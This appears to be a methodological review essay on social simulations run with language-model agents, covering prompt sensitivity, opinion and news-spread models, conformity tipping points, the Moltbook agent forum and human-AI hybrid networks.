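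*Epidemic Modeling with Generative Agents* (2026), a Virginia Tech dissertation, compares 21 configurations of language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the same kind of epidemic. In most of them, a persona's traits affected behaviour in the same direction, but the size of the effect differed several-fold. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted how its agents would behave as a group. The dissertation concludes that any such finding depends on both the prompt and the language model. It also concludes that these simulations support qualitative claims better than quantitative ones. This seems right for the epidemic, but in the echo chamber even the direction of an effect depended on the model.

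Choosing the most accurate language model can still leave a simulation sensitive to prompt wording. *Toward Evidence-Informed LLM Selection for Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) tested whether three models reproduced associations known from research. GPT-OSS did relatively well on one measure of this, but its housing-related differences were the most sensitive to prompt wording.

### A model without parameters?

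In *A parameter-free model for the online spread of far-right messages*, Zhong, Japkowicz and colleagues (2025) see language models as a way to get rid of parameters. Opinion models often include parameters, such as how easily people change their minds, that researchers cannot measure individually and can only tune together until the output looks right. Zhong and colleagues instead use GPT-4 to simulate people's reactions.

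The agents have an age, sex, race and level of education that match US census data. GPT-4 gives each agent a starting opinion between −10 (far right) and 10 (far left). When a right-leaning agent posts a message taken from Truth Social, the program sends GPT-4 a description of each follower, and GPT-4 returns that follower's new score. In five runs with 200 agents, the average opinion moved from nearly neutral to about −2.25 within 20 steps.

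The model still has parameters:

- **A limit on opinion change.** The program rejects any new score more than 2 points from the old one and asks again. Nobody has measured this limit in people, so it is a free parameter by Zhong and colleagues' own definition.
- **The prompt.** They tried several wordings and removed the statement that a friend or peer had sent the message, because it might make GPT-4 too trusting. In an ordinary opinion model, trust in the sender would be a number that readers could see and vary.
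- **The language model.** GPT-4 also sets the agents' starting opinions. It placed 32% of women on the right, compared with 45% and 48% in two surveys, and another model would probably start the simulation from a different distribution.

The design replaces some guesses with data by taking the network and posting rates from Twitter records. But calling it "parameter-free" discourages the tests it needs. Testing every combination of three limits, three wordings and two language models would take 18 versions. The design also needs a control with neutral messages, which Zhong and colleagues do not report, because GPT-4 might move the scores to the right merely from being prompted repeatedly for a new score.

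In the published formula, agents with positive scores post far-right messages, although the paper defines positive scores as left-leaning. This may only be a misprint, but someone should also check the signs in the code, which is public.

### If every method is sensitive

Every empirical method is sensitive to something, which is one objection to such audits. Surveys depend on question wording, and conventional agent-based models depend on their starting conditions. Ye and colleagues agree, but reply that other fields have developed routine checks for their own weaknesses, while few exist for simulations with language models.

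Wording is also harder to explore than a numerical parameter. A modeller can raise ε from 0.20 to 0.30 in small steps and see where the result changes, but different wordings of a profile don't lie on a scale. The best option is probably to write several acceptable versions, treat them as a sample and report how much the results vary among them. Two versions give only a rough idea of that variation, and a larger sample gives a better one.

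### What an audit costs

Ye and colleagues argue that the amount of testing should depend on the claim, in response to the objection that a full audit is impractical because TRAILS lists far more choices than any team could test. An exploratory study needs to show only that its result does not depend on one prompt, seed or model. A claim about a mechanism needs more tests, and policy advice needs the most. Researchers should also list what they did not test.

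A modest audit of the echo chamber could look like this:

| Version | Number |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 |
| Other levels of starting homophily | 2 |
| Other formats for the profiles | 2 |
| Other feed size, memory and activation probability, one at a time | 3 |
| Low homophily combined with each of the other formats | 2 |
| Total | 10 |

With three language models and 30 runs of each version, this design takes 900 runs, while testing all combinations of the same settings would take 6,480. The smaller design can miss interactions, so it includes two combinations of the settings most likely to matter.

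At an activation probability of 0.3, a run makes about 450 calls to a language model, since 30 agents act in each of 15 rounds. The whole audit needs about 432,000 calls, including the runs with more active agents. At the June 2025 prices that Larooij and Törnberg used, this costs about $22 with the cheapest OpenAI model and $430 with GPT-4.1. Longer prompts could make it several times as expensive, but the cost would still not justify skipping the audit for a simulation of this size. For a simulation with 100,000 calls per run, the same audit would cost between $4,500 and $90,000, which many teams could not afford.

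The right number of runs depends on how much the results vary. The published margins of error for the three levels of homophily imply that H had a standard deviation of about 0.02 to 0.04 between runs. With 30 runs per version, a researcher has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.015 to 0.03. With ten runs, the difference must be about 0.03 to 0.05 for the same chance of detection, which may be enough for a first look. These figures apply to repeated runs on what seems to be a single network. A better design would use the same 30 different networks and sets of profiles for every version. This needs no extra runs, but the results may vary more, so a small pilot should come first.

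Modellers can sometimes replace most of the calls to the language model with a formula. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) collected 462 decisions from a DeepSeek model using the original epidemic prompt, less than a tenth of the decisions in one run of 100 agents over 50 days. A curve fitted to these decisions then replaced the agents. The simplified model reproduced the main published patterns, including a flatter epidemic and, under some conditions, several waves of infection. But one coefficient for agents' response to rising case numbers was −1.77, compared with −0.65 in the original, so the simplified model matched the patterns but not the size of the response.

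This shortcut works for the epidemic simulation because each agent responds to its own symptoms and one number for the whole town. In the echo chamber simulation, agents respond to the text of particular posts, which a simple curve cannot represent. A modeller would also have to collect new decisions for every wording and every language model, although a few hundred calls for each would still cost far less than repeating the full simulation.

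## Networks in which AI agents are real members

When AI accounts are the population under study, it no longer matters whether an agent behaves like the person in its description. Measurement is also easier, because a researcher can put the same agent in the same situation a thousand times. But a result may hold only for the language model, instructions and platform that produced it, and companies replace their models every few months.

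### News sharing among 128 agents

*Learning dynamics from online-offline systems of LLM agents* (Tian, Mohler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simple equations can describe how language models pass on news. The team placed 128 agents, all running on a version of GPT-3.5, on random networks in which every agent had five neighbours. Each agent had a high or low level of each of five personality traits. Each run began when one agent shared a report of a protest or a violent attack in the Philippines. At each step, the program prompted every agent that had not shared the report to decide whether to share it, once for each neighbour that had. The team ran 50 simulations of 15 steps each, using ten reports.

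Their agent-based model gives the probability that an agent agrees to a single request:

P(share) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βₜ + βₛs))).

Here βₜ is a separate constant for each of the 32 personality profiles, s is 1 for a violent event and 0 for a peaceful one, and βₛ is the effect of violence. The mean-field model leaves out individual agents and their links. It divides the population into reluctant agents (U₁) and willing agents (U₂) that have not yet shared the report, and agents that have (E):

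dU₁/dt = −kτ₁U₁E

dU₂/dt = −kτ₂U₂E

dE/dt = k(τ₁U₁ + τ₂U₂)E

The number of neighbours, k, is 5, and τ₁ and τ₂ are the rates at which the report passes along a link to each group. The best fit was τ₁ = 0.013 and τ₂ = 0.285.

The agent-based model, which has 33 parameters, had a typical error of 4.1 percentage points in the share of agents that had passed on the report, compared with 2.2 points for the mean-field model, which has two parameters. The mean-field model's lower error does not make it a better explanation, because Tian and colleagues fitted it directly to the curve it was meant to reproduce, but fitted the agent-based model to individual decisions. When they gave the agent-based model the same two groups, its error rose to 13.9 points.

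The fitted rates also reflect the network and the program's rules, not just the agents' willingness to share. In a separate test without a network, the reluctant group agreed to share 5% of the time and the willing group 82%, far above τ₁ and τ₂. The fitted rates are lower partly because many of a sharer's neighbours on a network already have the news, and partly because the program stops asking an agent once all its neighbours have received it. Some agents may therefore never share the news, although the equations predict that everyone eventually will. Tian and colleagues always used five neighbours and one language model, so it is unclear whether the rates would hold with ten neighbours or a newer model.

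Personality affected sharing far more than content did. In a simpler version of the agent-based model, an agent low on all five traits has a 4% probability of sharing a peaceful report, and raising openness alone increases this to 99%. Extraversion and agreeableness also increased sharing. Agents were instructed to decide based on their personality, which probably explains much of this effect. Tian and colleagues conclude that agents share peaceful events more readily than violent ones, but this difference was not significant in the simpler model (p = 0.17).

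### Which parts of opinion models fit

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, studied opinions instead of sharing. Groups of 30 agents wrote posts about climate change, vaccines or gun control, and another program scored each post from −1 to 1. The agents ran on small versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3. The team then fitted this rule, with and without its various parts:

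zᵢ(t+1) = w₁zᵢ(t) + w₂z̄ᵢ(t) + w₃zᵢ(0) + w₄b.

An agent's next opinion is a weighted sum of its current opinion, the average opinion z̄ᵢ of its neighbours, its starting opinion and a fixed opinion b that all agents share, with weights that add up to 1. In some versions, neighbours with opinions similar to the agent's count for more. Probine and colleagues call this homophily, although it works more like a soft confidence bound.

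The shared opinion b, which they call bias, made the largest difference. On test runs that they had not used for fitting, it reduced the error in the average opinion by up to 88%. Attachment to the starting opinion and extra weight for similar neighbours added little. Here are four of the nine sets of fitted values:

| Model and topic | Current opinion, w₁ | Neighbours, w₂ | Starting opinion, w₃ | Bias, w₄ | Shared opinion, b |
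|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, gun control | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.002 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Gemma, vaccines | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Llama, gun control | 0.67 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Qwen, vaccines | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.002 | 0.22 | 0.49 |

With the values in the first row, populations with average starting opinions of −0.5 and 0.5 both end near 0.40. A modeller who used a classical rule without b would wrongly predict that the starting opinions determine the result.

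For Gemma on climate change, bias reduced the error in the average opinion by 14% but increased the error in the overall distribution of opinions by 12%. Some of the apparent bias may come from the scoring. Until an agent has posted, the scoring program rates the instructions that describe its stance. If it rates posts more positively than instructions, the first posts will look like a shift towards a shared opinion. Probine and colleagues acknowledge that b may combine several effects, including properties of the scoring.

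The strength of agents' preference for similar neighbours is practically unidentifiable in these data, because changing it altered the error by at most about 1%. For Llama on vaccines, the highest value tested fit best, but neighbours had a weight of only 0.04, so how agents divided that weight among them hardly mattered.

### How a starting majority can tip a population

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) found populations in which the starting opinions did decide the result. Their 50 agents choose between two opinions. At each step, one agent sees a list of everyone else's choices and picks a side, with no memory of its own earlier choice. If m is the share supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B, the agent picks A with probability

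P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

The parameter β measures conformity, and h is the language model's own preference, which is positive if the model favours A. This rule fitted nearly all combinations of nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions.

With strong conformity and a weak preference, the population has two stable states, one of which goes against the model's preference. This requires β > 1 and

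|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

At β = 2, the limit is 0.27. The rule also determines the starting share below which the preferred opinion loses in a large population:

| Preference h, with β = 2 | Tipping point for the preferred opinion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 29% |
| 0.3 | none, it wins from any start |

Gemma 3 27B, for example, preferred "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification". From an even split, the population always moved towards self-identification. When 30% supported it at the start, some runs went each way, and when 10% did, virtually all runs moved to biological sex classification. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the same model always ended up supporting renewables. Llama 3.1 8B showed no tipping point for the gender pair, which fits the small weight it gave to neighbours in the study by Probine and colleagues.

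De Marzo and colleagues tested 20 pairs of opinions with each of the nine models, starting each population with 95% of agents on the side the model did not prefer. The formula predicted well which populations kept that majority. This is good evidence that individual responses can predict group behaviour, at least when every agent sees every other. A majority against the model's preference could last for more than 60% of opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 30% with GPT-5 mini. The team calls such a majority "misaligned", although some of the pairs are matters of taste, such as pizza and pasta.

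Agents that never change their minds can push a population past the tipping point. In one test, 35 of them joined 50 ordinary agents, making up 41% of the enlarged group, and the new majority persisted after the 35 left. De Marzo and colleagues report that fewer than 10% can be enough for some pairs.

Rewording the prompt in five ways did not change the shape of the rule, but it shifted β and h enough to move some pairs across the boundary. Results with 20 to 500 agents suggest that larger groups may be slightly easier to tip.

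The starting share of each opinion is not enough to predict the outcome on a network, because agents respond to what they see. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, had 100 agents debate whether a ship is still the same ship after every part has been replaced. At first, up to 90% strongly disagreed and the rest strongly agreed. Agents running on a small Llama model often moved towards agreement, while those running on a small Gemma model hardly moved until the program told them their neighbours' opinions. Even then, a 10% minority who agreed grew substantially in the Gemma population only when links ran between the two camps and not within them. Conformity could explain this result, because on that network the disagreeing agents mostly saw neighbours who agreed. Cau and colleagues used only one network for each level of homophily,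 so some of the differences may be due to the particular networks.

### The structure of Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents similar to Reddit, opened in late January 2026 and provides data from outside the laboratory. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, collected its first three and a half days, with 6,159 active agents and 115,031 comments. Holtz drew a link from one agent to another if the first had replied to the second. The resulting network had 5,981 agents and 70,145 links, so the probability of a link from any given agent to another was 0.002. The right-hand column shows approximate values for a random network with the same numbers of agents and links:

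| Measure | Moltbook | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Links that run in both directions | 19.7% | 0.2% |
| Probability that two contacts of an agent are linked (average over agents) | 47% | 0.4% |
| Average path length | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Agents that the median agent replies to | 1 | 12 |
| Agents that reply to the median agent | 6 | 12 |

A random network reproduces the short paths but almost none of the other features. The average agent replied to about 12 others, but the median agent replied to only one, so a few very active accounts made most of the links. Holtz describes mutual links as rare compared with some human networks, where 30–70% of links are mutual, but they are still about 100 times as common as chance would produce.

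A fixed link probability would have become inaccurate within a few days. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, collected the network on February 2, when it had 17,417 agents and 161,320 links. By then the link probability had fallen by almost three-quarters, to about 0.0005, while the average number of agents each agent replied to had fallen only from 11.7 to 9.3. A modeller who kept the link probability at 0.002 as the population grew would have given each agent about 35 contacts.

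Hou and Ji also compared Moltbook with randomly rearranged networks that had the same link counts. Moltbook was more clustered and split more clearly into communities, so hubs alone do not explain its structure. Measured values also depend on how researchers define a link. *MoltGraph* (2026) reports clustering of 61–75% for networks built in other ways. Link counts in these networks are very unequal, but a power law fits them poorly, so Barabási and Albert's scale-free network is also only an approximation.

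The reply network does not show who read what. About 68% of posts in Holtz's data were in a single community, "general", and 93.5% of comments received no reply. A simulation that lets information travel only along reply links would therefore leave out much of what agents could read in public feeds.

The same problem affects tests that delete accounts. In *Emergence of fragility in LLM-based social networks* (AIhub, 2026), Francesco Bertolotti describes a Moltbook network of nearly 40,000 accounts that survived random deletions but broke apart when the most active accounts were removed. This result applies to the recorded links, but if the platform banned those accounts, the remaining agents could reply to others instead.

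In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analysed over 4 million posts by about 185,000 agents. Activity was very unequal, as in human communities, but unlike in those communities, upvotes grew less than proportionally with the size of a discussion.

### How far people shaped Moltbook

*When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how an agent's owner writes files that set its beliefs, personality and posting rules. Owners could also tell an agent to post something specific. Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that a security flaw let people post directly as any agent, and that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the platform claimed.

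Li tried to separate automatic posts from ones that people had prompted. Many agents check Moltbook on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so Li measured how regularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the time between its posts by the average. Li classed accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% were in between. None of the six viral stories that Li traced, such as the founding of an AI religion, clearly began with an autonomous agent.

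Timing is weak evidence of human involvement. An agent that checks the site every four hours but posts only half the time, at random, has a ratio of 0.71, which is ambiguous under Li's method. One long interruption can raise the ratio further. An agent with nine gaps of four hours and one of 48 has a ratio of about 1.6, and Moltbook's 44-hour outage during the study could have produced such a gap. *Form Without Function* (2026) found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents, although their typical gaps of under four minutes, and often under one, indicate automation. That analysis included comments, while Li used only posts.

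Li's main check used the restart, when every owner had to log their agents in again. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, well above their overall share. This suggests that their owners were more attentive, but it doesn't show that people prompted their posts. The 54.8% is therefore better read as the share of accounts with irregular timing than as the share under human direction.

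Li found that four accounts had produced 32% of all comments, and that their share of activity fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened. A model fitted to data from before the intervention would partly describe these four accounts and the lack of a rule against them.

Human influence is part of the system if researchers are studying a platform where people configure and prompt their agents. But it contaminates the data if they want to know what language models do when left alone, and a controlled simulation is then better evidence.

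### People and AI agents in one network

Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, put people and AI agents into the same network, a five-by-five grid. The question was whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. About half of the positions started with a statement that it does, and the rest with a statement that it does not. In each of eight rounds, a new participant at each position read the three to five statements from that position and its neighbours, chose the one they thought the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it.

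The human-only network used 200 people. The mixed network used 100 people and 100 responses from xAI's Grok-4-Fast. Participants did not know who had written which statement. Another language model scored each statement as 1 (yes), 0 (neutral or both) or −1 (no). Polarisation is the variance of these scores, and neighbour agreement is the correlation between each position's score and its neighbours' average score.

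| Network | Runs | Final polarisation | Final neighbour agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 1 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| AI only | 21 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Mixed | 1 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

Gaubert and colleagues suggest that AI agents may help people reach agreement, but rightly stress that the results are preliminary. The published margin of error for the AI-only network implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 across individual runs. If the other networks vary as much, a difference of 0.25 between two single runs could easily be due to chance. Detecting a true difference of that size with 80% probability would take about 23 runs of each network, or roughly 4,600 people for the human-only network and 2,300 for the mixed one.

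The instructions may affect the results as much as the mix of participants does. Final polarisation was 0.57 when AI agents gave their own opinion, compared with 0.36 when they gave the group's likely view. Participants in the main comparison were also guessing what others would accept, so lower polarisation does not show that anyone changed their mind. High agreement between neighbours does not show consensus either, because two opposing camps on separate halves of the grid would also produce it.

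### Parameters that experiments could supply

Even if these results do not hold up, the method could give modellers numbers they now have to assume or infer from platform records.

| Parameter | How an experiment could measure it |
|---|---|
| Conformity β and preference h for people | show each person a random split of opinions and record their choice |
| Influence of people and of AI on each other | randomly vary who wrote a statement and compare its effect on human and AI readers |
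| Trust in a source known to be AI (λ₂ in the lock-in model) | randomly vary the label on the same statement |
| Drift towards neutral statements | compare each statement before and after rewriting |
| Attachment to a starting opinion | bring the same people back for several rounds |

The existing data could provide a rough estimate for the fourth row, separately for people and for Grok. The third row requires a new experiment because the participants never saw any labels. The last row also requires one because each person took part only once.

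Researchers could then test the parameters by measuring them in one set of networks and using them to predict the outcome in others with a different share of AI agents or a different language model. Such an experiment cannot supply a realistic link probability, because the researchers choose the links themselves. They need platform records of which accounts see each other's posts to estimate it.
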